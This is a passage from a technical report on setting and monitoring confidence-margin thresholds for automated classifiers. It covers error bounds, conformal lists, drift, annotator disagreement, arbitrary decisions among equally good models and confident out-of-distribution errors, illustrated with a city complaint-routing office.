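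| Margin threshold | Unflagged | Mistakes | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .90 | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.3% | pass |
| .70 | 650 | 17 | 2.6% | 3.9% | pass |
| .50 | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 5.3% | fail |

The office uses .70. A threshold of .50 might well meet the target too, since its observed error rate is 4%, but 800 complaints aren't enough to show that it does.

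Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure for neural networks uses a binomial bound of this kind with a different search. It sorts the labelled cases by confidence and tests a threshold in the middle. If the bound meets the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold, and if not, a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 labelled cases need about 13 tests. To allow for the repeated tests, the procedure gives each one a thirteenth of the total permitted chance of failure.

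Testing many rules at once loosens the upper bound on each rule's error rate. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested 315 combinations of confidence score, threshold and number of labelled images on one image classifier with 92.9% accuracy. The best rule based on entropy accepted 846 of 1,000 labelled images and made 15 mistakes on them, an error rate of 1.8%. The upper bound was 4.0% because it had to hold for all 315 rules together. For a single rule chosen in advance, it would have been about 2.7%. On 10,000 new images, the rule's error rate was 2.05%, below the 5% target.

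In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) apply the same idea to language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. They use comparisons labelled by people to choose a confidence threshold that guarantees a given rate of agreement with human judgments. If a cheap model's confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. In one test, the system guaranteed over 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the comparisons. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a threshold on the top probability is also a threshold on the margin.

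### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. It returns a list of categories for each case and promises that a chosen share of the lists, such as 90%, will include the right one. The steps are short:

1. For each labelled case, subtract the probability of the right category from 1.
2. Sort the results. With 99 labelled cases and a 90% target, take the 90th smallest.
3. For a new case, list every category for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than that value.

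Suppose the 90th smallest value is .75. Then every department with a probability of at least .25 goes on the list, so cases A and B get the same shortlists as they did under Ha's rule at .25. The office can flag A because its list has two departments, and accept the classifier's choice for B.

The guarantee applies to all the lists together, not to the automatic decisions alone. Suppose 70 of 100 complaints get a single department and 10 of those are wrong, while the other 30 get longer lists that all include the right department. Then 90% of the lists include the right department, as guaranteed, but the error rate among automatic decisions is 10/70, or 14%. An office that wants to limit this error rate, called the selective risk, should use a method that bounds it directly.

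### How many labelled cases it takes

A threshold may meet its target even when the office has too little data to prove it. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labelled, unflagged cases an office needs for an 80% chance of proving that accuracy is at least 90%. It also considers offices that want a separate proof for each of several groups, with at most a 5% chance that any of the proofs is false.

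| Groups | True error rate | Labelled cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Adding groups only slowly raises the number of cases needed per group, although fifty groups still need 22,500 cases in total. The gap between the true error rate and the limit matters far more. If the limit is 10%, the office needs about 30 times as many cases when the true error rate is 9% as when it is 5%.

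Higher targets can also reduce coverage abruptly. Priye and colleagues applied the same method to a filter for abusive comments, a classifier of skin lesions, and a language model that chooses which software tools to call.

| System | Overall accuracy | Coverage, 80% target | Coverage, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 83% | 79% | 17% |
| Comments | 89% | 100% | 97% |
| Skin lesions | 86% | 100% | 52% |

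The comment filter's overall accuracy was just below 90%, so it could reach the higher target by flagging very few cases. The tool-calling model's overall accuracy was only six points lower, but it had to flag most of its cases, perhaps partly because its confidence scores separated right and wrong calls less well.

Rare diseases combine both difficulties. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 2,660 unflagged cases, from about 26,600 ultra-rare patients. Certifying 70% accuracy would take only about 50 unflagged cases, from about 500 patients. The gap is large mainly because their program was right for about 81% of the patients in its most confident tenth, barely above the 80% target.

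These counts also assume independent cases. In the rare-disease data, classifications of patients with the same disease tended to be right or wrong together, so the sample was only as informative as about a third as many independent cases. When Jiang and colleagues tested certified thresholds on diseases absent from the labelled cases, the error rate exceeded the certified limit in 11% to 44% of trials. An office could have the same problem if many of its labelled complaints came from one apartment block.

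### A separate threshold for each category

A single threshold can meet the overall target but work badly for one category. Fumera and colleagues show that if the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best tradeoff between mistakes and rejected cases, and separate thresholds for each category do better. For example, a classifier's probabilities might be too high for Housing and too low for Roads, so that a margin of .30 is risky when Housing has the top score but safe when Roads does.

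*SCRIB* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find a threshold for each category. A case's list includes every category whose score reaches that category's threshold, and a case with more than one category on its list goes to a person. If the thresholds were .50 for Housing, .30 for Noise and .20 for Roads, case A's list would be Housing and Noise. Case B's list would be Housing and Roads, even though Noise scored slightly higher than Roads.

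The user sets a maximum error rate for each category. The program then searches for thresholds that minimise

share of cases flagged + 10,000 × (sum of squared excess error rates)

The excess is how far a category's error rate is above its limit. Because of the large multiplier, even one point of excess in one category adds as much to the total as flagging every case. The search starts from random thresholds and changes one at a time, keeping the change that lowers the total most, until no single change helps. Lin and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

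The method was tested on medical data, including sleep recordings. N1, a stage of light sleep, is hard to recognise, while waking is easy. The table shows how far, on average, the categories exceeded their limits on new data, in percentage points.

| Data | Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure | One shared threshold, same search | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, first collection | 8.6 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
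| Sleep, second collection | 16.9 | 16.3 | 0.9 |
| Heart recordings | 46.2 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 5.7 | 13.7 | 3.7 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure is meant to limit only the overall error rate, so high error in some categories does not mean it failed. The table shows how high that error can be when only the overall rate is limited. The improvement on X-rays could be due to chance, because one category had only 34 images for choosing and testing thresholds.

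Separate thresholds need more labelled cases, because each one must be set using cases from its own category. Lin and colleagues suggest setting separate thresholds only for the categories that matter most or are unusually hard or easy, and using one shared threshold for the rest. They also point out that their error bound doesn't apply to the cases used to find the thresholds, so the office needs a second labelled set to check the result.

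### Settings in deployed software

Some commercial products let users set a margin threshold directly. Tungsten Automation's *Confident and Unconfident Classification Results* describes document-sorting software that assigns a document to the class with the highest confidence if that confidence and its distance to the next alternative each exceed a set minimum. The 1989 digit reader used a similar rule. The software then compares the result with additional thresholds for its class and labels it "confident" or "unconfident". A user must confirm an unconfident result.

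Users set the thresholds for this later check separately for each class. If they set none for a class, the software displays every valid result for that class in green, the colour for confident results. An office could therefore assume that a green result is confident when no threshold was set.

Rasa, a toolkit for building chatbots, also has an "ambiguity threshold" for the gap between the two most likely interpretations of a user's message. If the gap is smaller than the threshold, which is .1 by default, the chatbot can ask the user to rephrase. With the same setting, the city office would flag only case J, whose margin is .03, and miss case A, whose margin is .21. A default can't reflect an office's costs, capacity or error rate, so the office should test it on labelled complaints before relying on it.

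### Why a threshold goes stale

A threshold can stop working when a new version of the classifier changes the scale of its scores, as in the earlier example of doubled logits. It can also stop working when the letters change, even if the classifier stays the same.

Priye and colleagues tested two such changes in a classifier of requests to a digital assistant. They first increased the share of requests that fitted none of its categories. When these made up 30% of all requests, accuracy on the unflagged ones fell to 75.3%, below the original target of 90%. When they gave such requests more weight in the old labelled data and chose the thresholds again, accuracy rose to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. This correction used the exact new shares, which an office would have to estimate. With estimated shares, accuracy was 86.7% and coverage 68.7%.

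The second change altered the right answers but not the requests, much as if the city moved boiler noise from the Housing department to the Noise department. Reweighting old cases couldn't help because the requests would look the same. When 5% of the confident right decisions became wrong, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3% but left coverage at only 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold could meet the target.

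The effect on workload can be just as large. Doku set an error cut-off that 5% of film-rating predictions exceeded. On later ratings, new users and new films, between 14% and 15.8% exceeded it. Doku measured prediction errors rather than margins, but a similar shift in an office's margins would turn 50 flags a day into about 150.

Sometimes no choice of threshold helps. *VX-One* (2026) reports a median margin of 1.000 for one type of network attack that was missing from the classifier's training data, so even a very strict threshold would have left most of these cases unflagged.

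A conservative threshold offers some protection when the documents change. *CARE* (2026) checks medical summaries for missing information, with a limit of 15% on the rate of omissions. When thresholds chosen on one collection of documents were applied to another, 19 of 20 stayed within the limit, and the other reached 15.5%. Most had started well below the limit, which left room for the rate to rise. *CARE* still recommends setting the threshold again for a new kind of document, because the guarantee no longer applies and the old threshold may flag more than necessary.

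*ShiftGuard* doesn't show how quickly thresholds become outdated. Despite the paper's name, Gogulapati tested only ordinary images from the same collection and states that the results are not evidence about changed data.

### How to monitor a threshold

The easiest check is to count the flags, which requires no labelled cases. An office that expects 120 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 10, should investigate a day with 160. Rabanser and Papernot also recommend statistical tests that compare the features of new cases with those of old ones, again without labels.

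Both can miss a change that matters. If another department takes over boiler noise, the letters and their margins stay the same. Confidence can also fail to signal a problem when the inputs do change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers on increasingly damaged images. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% improved accuracy on the rest. This benefit shrank to zero as the damage increased, and the models' confidence didn't reveal the problem.

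The office also needs to check a random sample of unflagged decisions, because reviewing only the flagged ones would miss every mistake with a wide margin. But random checks are slow to reveal a rise in the error rate. Suppose the classifier decides 880 complaints a day on its own, its error rate rises from 3% to 5%, and the office checks 5% of those decisions, or 44 a day. After a week of five working days, the office would expect to find 11 mistakes instead of about 7, a difference that could easily be chance. After four weeks it would expect 44 instead of 26, which is fairly clear evidence. By then the classifier would have misdirected about 350 more complaints than at the old error rate.

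Priye and colleagues found the same difficulty in their simulation, where a monitor also checked 5% of cases. After a change that made 2.5% of the confident, correct decisions wrong, the monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

Because alarms come late, an office should decide in advance how to respond to one. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) uses a separate threshold for each known population of inputs, and a stricter one for inputs that match none of them. After an alarm, it applies the stricter threshold to every input. An office could do the same while it labels new complaints, but it would need enough reviewers to handle the extra flags.

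## Uncertain, contested and arbitrary decisions

A threshold determines how many complaints go to a reviewer, but it doesn't show why the decisions about them are disputable. A decision can be disputable for several reasons, and a small margin is a much better sign of some than of others.

### Four meanings of "disputable"

- The input is ambiguous if its true margin is small. Even a perfect classifier reading the same letter would find two departments almost equally probable.
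- The model has learned too little if its class scores are far from the true probabilities because it has seen too few similar letters. More labelled examples would change the scores.
- Informed people disagree if staff who know the job and have read the letter choose different departments. The share of staff who choose the most popular department, minus the share who choose the next, measures how divided they are.
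- The decision is arbitrary if an equally accurate classifier, trained slightly differently, would have chosen another department.

Researchers often call ambiguity in the input "aleatoric uncertainty" and a model's lack of knowledge "epistemic uncertainty." They call conflicting decisions by equally good models "predictive multiplicity." *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines this for a set of classifiers that perform almost as well as a chosen baseline.

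A small margin should reveal an ambiguous input if the scores are close to the true probabilities. It reveals a lack of knowledge only if that lack happens to bring the top two scores close together, which softmax does not guarantee. It reveals disagreement among staff only if the training labels recorded it. It should often reveal an arbitrary decision, because a small change in the model can reverse a close one, but this depends on how much the scores vary between models.

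The remedies also differ. The office can ask the resident for more information about an ambiguous letter, label more letters of an unfamiliar kind, settle a policy question its staff disagree on, or average several models to make decisions less arbitrary.

### Four hard letters

Case C is the damp complaint from the first section. The other three letters are new, and all the scores are invented.

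| Case | Letter | Housing, Noise, Roads | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | A broken window and a neighbour's late parties | .49, .47, .04 | .02 |
| N | A bad scan in which "road" is the only clear word | .03, .05, .92 | .87 |
| R | Drilling by a road crew at night | .01, .05, .94 | .89 |
| C | Damp on a bedroom wall | .97, .02, .01 | .95 |

The letter in case M belongs to two departments and should go to both. The margin works well here, but a reviewer who may pick only one department can't fix the problem.

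Case N is ambiguous, because nobody could tell from one word what the resident wanted. An ideal classifier would give it a small margin. This one has seen few garbled letters and has learned that "road" usually means Roads, so its lack of knowledge hides the ambiguity. (The next section covers unfamiliar inputs in more detail.)

In case R the letter is clear, but six of the office's ten staff think noise from roadworks belongs to Roads and four think it belongs to Noise. The office trained its classifier on majority votes, so every such letter in the training data was labelled Roads, and the classifier scores Roads well above Noise.

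Case C went to Housing, and the office's records count that as correct. The resident disagrees and wants Roads to deal with it, because the water comes from a broken drain in the street. The margin of .95 is the difference between the classifier's top two scores for the letter, so it can't show that the resident objects or that the letter left out the drain.

### Do models hesitate where people disagree?

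To test this, researchers need several people's labels for each case. CIFAR-10H provides labels from about 51 people for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. FER+ provides labels from up to ten people for each photograph of a face, in eight categories such as sadness, fear and neutral. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight image classifiers on each collection and compared them with the human votes.

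All eight models agreed on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H photographs and 33.5% of the FER+ photographs where the people were not unanimous, as a share of all photographs in each set. However, a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement, and CIFAR-10H has far more human voters than models. If every voter, human or model, gave an odd answer to 2% of images at random, 51 people would all agree on 36% of images and eight models would all agree on 85%. The observed figures were 35.7% and 83.5%, so occasional odd answers could account for most of the difference between people and models.

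The same explanation doesn't work for FER+. Its annotators all agreed on 28.0% of images, which implies that each person dissented about 12% of the time. Eight models with the same dissent rate would all agree on 36% of images, but the actual models all agreed on 56.3%. The models therefore agreed with each other about facial expressions more than the annotators did.

Singh and Pakrashi also measured rank correlations between human disagreement and each model's uncertainty, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. They measured uncertainty by the top score and by entropy, not by the margin. The correlations were .24 to .35 on CIFAR-10H and .41 to .55 on FER+, which they call weak to moderate.

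They add that a confidence threshold does little to remove the images that divide people. Their averages suggest it does somewhat better. They measured human disagreement by the entropy of the votes, scaled from 0 to 1, and set a threshold of .95 on the average top score. We can calculate the average disagreement for the images that would be flagged from their figures for all images and for those above the threshold.

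| Collection | Coverage | Human disagreement, unflagged images | Human disagreement, flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 84.0% | .057 | .17 |
| FER+ | 49.1% | .156 | .33 |

People disagreed two to three times as much about the flagged images as about the others. Flagging therefore identifies divisive images to some extent, but it misses many, especially in FER+.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the flags. Where the models agreed and people did not, most of the models were wrong on only 8 of 5,044 CIFAR-10H images and 103 of 1,195 FER+ images. An office that only wants to catch mistakes would miss very few by leaving those CIFAR-10H images unflagged. If it wants to know which decisions its own staff would argue about, it would miss many of those decisions.

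Results from research on language are also mixed. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. ChaosNLI, published by Nie and colleagues in 2020, collects many people's answers to such questions, and *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) cites it as evidence that many examples never reach a consensus. In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that every language model it tested became less certain as annotators disagreed more. But the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones and further from the human labels, so a more capable model may not be better at identifying what people dispute.

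The ambiguity that a program builds into an image may also differ from the ambiguity that people see. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), people relabelled a set of highly ambiguous computer-generated images. They disagreed about 80.52% of the images, as one would hope, but their majority label differed from the original label for about a third of them.

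### What majority votes erase

Case R illustrates a common criticism of standard training. If the office reduces ten opinions to one label before training, the training data omit the four dissenting opinions. No confidence score or threshold can then recover the split from that letter's label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises a growing body of language research critical of majority labels for this reason.

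How much a majority vote erases depends on how the office collects the votes. Suppose that 60% of a large staff would send roadworks noise to Roads and 40% to Noise, and that the office picks new voters at random for each training letter. A classifier that learns the resulting label frequencies exactly will have these margins:

| Label for each training letter | Share labelled Roads | Margin learned |
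|---|---|---|
| One person's choice | 60% | .20 |
| Majority of 3 | 65% | .30 |
| Majority of 11 | 75% | .51 |
| Majority of 101 | 98% | .96 |

Labels from one person per letter therefore preserve the disagreement across many similar letters, and larger panels remove more of it. If the same ten people vote six to four on every such letter, as in case R, the margin approaches 1.

Singh and Pakrashi attribute their models' unwarranted agreement to single-label training. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, because they trained no models on the full votes. Their models matched human disagreement better on FER+, where the training labels were majority votes, than on CIFAR-10H, where they weren't. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

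One reply is to train on label distributions, also called soft labels. For a letter like case R, the training target becomes .60 for Roads and .40 for Noise instead of 1 for Roads. The usual training loss for that letter is

−(.60 × ln p_Roads + .40 × ln p_Noise)

which is lowest when the classifier's probabilities are also .60 and .40. The margin becomes .20, and a threshold of .25 flags the letter. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* goes further and argues that when the uncertainty is genuine, the distribution of labels is itself the ground truth. This suits case R, where no fact settles the matter until the office adopts a policy. It suits case N less well, because the resident did mean something, and ten guesses about an unreadable letter don't make all ten partly right.

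*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) credits Peterson and colleagues (2019) with showing that image classifiers become more robust when trained on soft labels, which record the distribution of people's labels. But soft labels also change what the margin means. A margin of .20 might come from a model that confidently predicts a split among staff, or from one that is uncertain how to classify the letter. The same paper cites Baan and colleagues, who argue that ordinary calibration measures fail to separate a model's confidence from variation in human labels.

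Keeping each annotator's views separate avoids some of this confusion. A model might predict that the six staff who favour Roads will choose it and the other four will choose Noise. The reviewer would then see a stable difference of opinion, which a new policy could resolve. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that Khurana and colleagues (2024) improved calibration by keeping information about individual annotators, and that Fleisig and colleagues (2024) improved performance on subjective tasks by modelling disagreement. Both replies cost more than ordinary training, because the office needs several labels for at least some letters.

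### Equally good models that disagree

An office that trains its classifier twice will usually get two slightly different models. The two may be about equally accurate overall yet decide some residents' cases differently. In *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021) used an automated tool to train many classifiers on each of several datasets and kept the best ones, whose performance differed by less than 5%. These classifiers disagreed on 10.64% to 28.81% of the validation cases, depending on the dataset.

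This is a strict measure, since a case counts if any two classifiers in the pool disagree. If nine of ten classifiers choose Housing and one chooses Noise, the case counts in full, although only 9 of the 45 pairs disagree about it. Adding classifiers to the pool can raise the total but never lower it.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, compared models in pairs, which is closer to the office's situation when it retrains. They used nine chemical datasets, each with two categories, and trained each model on a new random sample from the same pool of examples. Two such models differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but gave different answers for 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases.

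With two categories, exactly one model is wrong whenever two models disagree, so we can use their error and disagreement rates to calculate how many mistakes they share. On the BACE collection, models were wrong 22.1% of the time on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 16.1% of molecules. The two error rates add up to 44.2%. Subtracting the 16.1% where only one model is wrong leaves 28.1%, which counts each shared mistake twice, so both models are wrong on about 14% of molecules. The two models therefore share nearly two-thirds of their mistakes, and comparing their predictions would never reveal these. Prastalo and Jablonka likewise note that stable predictions need not be correct.

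### Does a small margin reveal an arbitrary decision?

*Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) argues that scores from a single model describe only that model and can't capture disagreement among equally good models. This is strictly true, but one model's margin can still predict well where others will disagree.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) report the most direct test in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. They trained many copies of the language model BERT with different random seeds and kept 100 whose error rates were within three percentage points of the best. One task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the other was whether a film review is positive. For each case, they compared the margin with the share of model pairs that disagreed. The table gives the strength of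 the rank correlation, where a higher number means that small margins go more closely with disagreement.

| Score | Sentence pairs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of one model | .786 | .674 |
| Margin after averaging 5 models | .851 | .748 |
| Margin after averaging 10 models | .884 | .758 |
| Banerjee and colleagues' score, 10 models | .893 | .762 |

Their own score subtracts a penalty if small changes to the input change the models' outputs. With either one model or ten, the penalty improves very little on the margin alone, although they emphasise its benefit. Averaging several models helps much more. Both tasks have only two categories, so the results don't show how the margin compares with the top score when there are three departments.

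The chemistry results are less favourable. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked cases by one model's entropy, which gives the same order as the margin when there are two categories. The least certain 10% of cases contained 21% to 47% of the changes in decision between retrained models, compared with 10% for a random choice. The 10% of cases that retrained models disagreed about most often contained 25% to 60%. An office that can retrain its classifier once or twice should therefore compare the models' decisions directly rather than rely on the margin alone.

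A single margin is only a partial guide to whether retraining would change a classification, because it doesn't show how much the margin varies between retrained models. Suppose a case's logit margin is normally distributed across retrained models with a standard deviation of 1. If the average margin is 1, about 16% of the models will put the case in the other category. If the average is 2, only about 2% will. But if the standard deviation is 2, an average of 2 also gives about 16%. The standard deviation is likely to be higher for unusual cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) found that conflicting predictions were more common for cases that were both unusual and close to the boundary.

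The flag can also be arbitrary. In an example from Watson-Daniels and colleagues, two models perform almost equally well and make the same yes-or-no decisions, but one gives a case a 9.3% risk and the other 40.0%. The margins are .81 and .20, so with a threshold of .25 only the second model would send the case to a person.

Averaging models can make decisions less dependent on chance. When Prastalo and Jablonka averaged five models trained on different random samples, the rate of changed answers fell by 40% to 54%, with no loss of accuracy. Averaging five models trained on the same sample with different starting points didn't consistently reduce that rate. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes other methods, such as correcting biases found in validation data near a case, or adjusting pairs of models where their predictions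 differ. None of these methods would settle case R, because models trained on the same majority votes will all assign it to Roads.

### Flagging and the right to contest

A flag is an internal signal that depends on the office's classifier, its threshold and the number of reviewers it can afford. The resident usually doesn't know whether a decision was flagged. A right to contest lets the resident start a review, give reasons and add facts that weren't in the letter. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires such a right for some fully automated decisions.

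The right to appeal shouldn't depend on the margin. If the office accepted appeals only against flagged decisions, the resident in case C couldn't mention the drain. The resident in case G couldn't appeal either, although the classifier got that complaint wrong with a margin of .63. A resident may also object to the categories or the policy, for example by arguing that night drilling should always count as noise, and class scores don't measure whether that argument is sound.

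Arbitrary decisions give residents another reason to object. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that relying on one medical model exposes some patients to diagnoses that depend on a random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that such arbitrariness has raised concerns about procedural fairness, the fairness of how a decision is reached. A resident could reasonably make this complaint even about a correct decision, but would need to know that an equally good model had disagreed, which only the office can check.

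Appeals can't replace flags, because many residents won't know that their complaint went to the wrong department, or won't have time to object. In cases A and J, a flag can bring the mistake to a reviewer before the resident spends weeks waiting for the wrong department to reply.

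## Errors with a large margin, and groups flagged unequally

The classifier got case G wrong with a margin of .63, so a threshold of .25 didn't flag it for review. Errors like this can happen when the letter is unlike anything in the training data, the right department is missing from the list, or a misleading detail favours the wrong department. They tend to cluster in particular kinds of case, so a single threshold can work well for some residents and badly for others.

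### Inputs far from the training data

A classifier can give a very large margin to an input that looks nothing like its training examples. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network whose units pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

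If we multiply all the numbers in an input by a growing factor, the input may cross several borders between regions, but it eventually stays in one. Each logit then changes linearly with the factor, and logits with different slopes move apart without limit. The logit margin therefore keeps growing, and the probability margin approaches 1.

Suppose the office's network takes word counts as input, and a faulty scanner copies the same page many times. The logits below are invented and have slopes of 0.5 for Housing, 0.3 for Noise and 0.1 for Roads.

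| Copies of the page | Logits for Housing, Noise, Roads | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.0, 4.2, 1.0 | 1.8 | .71 |
| 50 | 26.0, 16.2, 5.0 | 9.8 | .9999 |

The copies add no information, but they change the classifier's output from a tie to near certainty. The theorem covers almost every direction in which an input can grow, and its one condition (that no two categories have identical slopes) nearly always holds. Rescaling the logits doesn't stop the margin from growing.

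Photographs are a partial exception, because pixel values have a maximum. To test images within that limit, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until a network gave it a top score of .999, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. In each of the four networks, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a top score above .95. The runner-up class in those images scored below .05, so the margin was above .90.

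Real photographs that belong to none of a network's classes can also get large margins. A network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 categories, such as cats and trucks, gave photographs of house numbers an average top score of .80, which implies an average margin of at least .60. A threshold on the top score that accepted 95% of ordinary test photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Hein and colleagues reduced that 78% to 12% by adding noise images to the training data and training the network to give all ten categories equal probability on them. Accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't suffer. But the network still accepted 71% of CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other objects in a similar style, compared with 72% before the extra training. It also still became overconfident when the multiplier was large enough. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated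 Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents this. The proof concerns inputs very far from the training data, and an office is more likely to receive letters that are only somewhat unfamiliar.

### When the right category is missing

A letter about a stray dog belongs to none of the three departments. Suppose its logits are 2 for Roads and −1 for each of the others, while an ordinary letter about a pothole has logits of 8 for Roads and 5 for each of the others. Softmax gives both letters the same probabilities, .91 for Roads and .05 for each other department, so both have a margin of .86. Only the overall level of the logits shows that the dog letter matches every department poorly.

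Recent models that choose from a list have the same problem. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists in three datasets. The models' average confidence in their pick was still .49 to .71 on one dataset and .74 to .87 on the other two. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos and found that removing the correct answer barely lowered their confidence in the option they chose.

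One fix is to add a "none of the above" category, but how well it works depends on the other options. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, models picked it for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random wrong choices, but for only 7% to 37% of lists from the European Court of Human Rights dataset. The video models gave it almost no probability.

Models can also put cases that do have a right answer in the extra category. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) withheld the true class in 30% of its multiple-choice questions. When the wrong options were plausible, most models guessed one of them. Implausible options led the models to choose "none of the above" more often, but the true class was on the list for most of the additional choices.

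### Hiding the relevant abstracts

Jiang and colleagues tested directly whether the margin can show that an answer is missing. They used SciFact, the collection of scientific claims and research abstracts on which the margin had outperformed the top score. They had a search model score 5,183 abstracts for each of 300 claims, then hid a random 10%, 25% or 50% of the abstracts. This left 8.7%, 23.7% or 50.3% of the claims, respectively, with no relevant abstract.

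The same scores were used to judge whether any relevant abstract was still present and, if one was, whether the top-scoring abstract was relevant. The table gives the AUROC of three signals.

| Question | Signal | 10% hidden | 25% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the leader right? | Leader's score | .759 | .753 | .794 |
| | Margin | .835 | .833 | .836 |
| | Leader minus the average of the next nine | .814 | .809 | .857 |
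| Is any relevant abstract present? | Leader's score | .696 | .717 | .724 |
| | Margin | .647 | .680 | .696 |
| | Leader minus the average of the next nine | .673 | .717 | .738 |

The margin did better than the top class's score on the first question at every level of hiding, but was the worst of the three signals on the second. This is because the margin cancels the offset that the scores share. Part of that offset comes from irrelevant factors, such as the length of the input, but part reflects how well the input fits the list as a whole. When the relevant abstracts are missing, the remaining scores may all be low while the gap between the top two stays wide.

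The test is slightly biased against the margin, because hiding abstracts at random often removes the runner-up, which changes the margin. The three levels are not independent trials, since each larger set of hidden abstracts includes the smaller ones. Still, a similar experiment on matching medical terms to a reference list supports the result. With a quarter of the list hidden, the top match's cosine similarity had an AUROC of .841 for detecting a missing entry, against .787 for the margin. On another collection, with 10% hidden, the AUROCs were .902 and .684.

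Jiang and colleagues predicted that the leader's score would also beat the margin under BM25, a method that adds up points for shared words, but the margin did better at two of the three levels. BM25 scores depend heavily on how many words a term has and how rare they are. When the researchers subtracted the total weight of the term's own words from the leader's score, the AUROC rose to between .767 and .775, higher than for the margin or the unadjusted score at every level.

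An office therefore needs a second check on whether the letter fits the list, and the check needs a scale that means the same thing for every letter. Suppose its program counts words shared with past letters:

| Letter | Leader's score | Runner-up's score | Usual leader's score at this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pub, 150 words | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| Stray dog, 300 words | 15 | 9 | 26 |

The margins are equal, and the dog letter has the higher top score. The office can tell that it fits badly only by comparing it with other letters of the same length. The office should flag a letter if it fails either check, much as the 1989 digit reader required both a large margin and a high top score.

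The office can choose the second threshold with its own version of the experiment. It could rebuild the classifier without Roads, run old Roads letters through it, and count how many the second check catches. This takes some work, but the office already has the letters. The second check's flags will also add to the reviewers' workload.

### Misleading cues

The classifier may rely on the wrong detail even when the right category is on the list and the letter looks ordinary. Suppose nearly all past letters that mention a landlord went to Housing. A tenant who writes about a pothole and mentions the landlord twice could get a high score for Housing. The margin would be wide because mentioning a landlord is a strong cue for Housing, even though the landlord has nothing to do with the complaint.

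Chest X-rays provide a more serious example. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have received any treatment yet.

Sahoo and colleagues measured the effect of a cue by pasting the same birds onto different backgrounds, which gave 23,176 composite images. In their main tests, a swap between land and water moved the margin 1.39 to 1.67 times as much as a swap between two backgrounds of the same type. It moved the average of the top two logits only 1.04 to 1.09 times as much. In these models, the margin therefore partly measures whether the bird and its background match. Pasted images can look unnatural, so natural photographs might give somewhat different ratios.

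### The canary method

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for a signal that could reveal confident errors. One of their networks describes each image with 768 features before computing the logits. They point out that the top score is a single number, so small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave it essentially unchanged. The logit margin has the same weakness because it is one weighted sum of the features, and an image can become very strange without changing it.

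Their detector, CANARY, adds a check on whether an image looks typical of the category the network chose:

1. Take the features of the training images that the network classified correctly, and remove the 512 directions in which they vary most. The top score already reflects most of the information in those directions.
2. For a new image, measure the distance in the remaining directions to the 100th nearest training image of the chosen category.
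3. Convert this distance and the top score into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images as the reference.
4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

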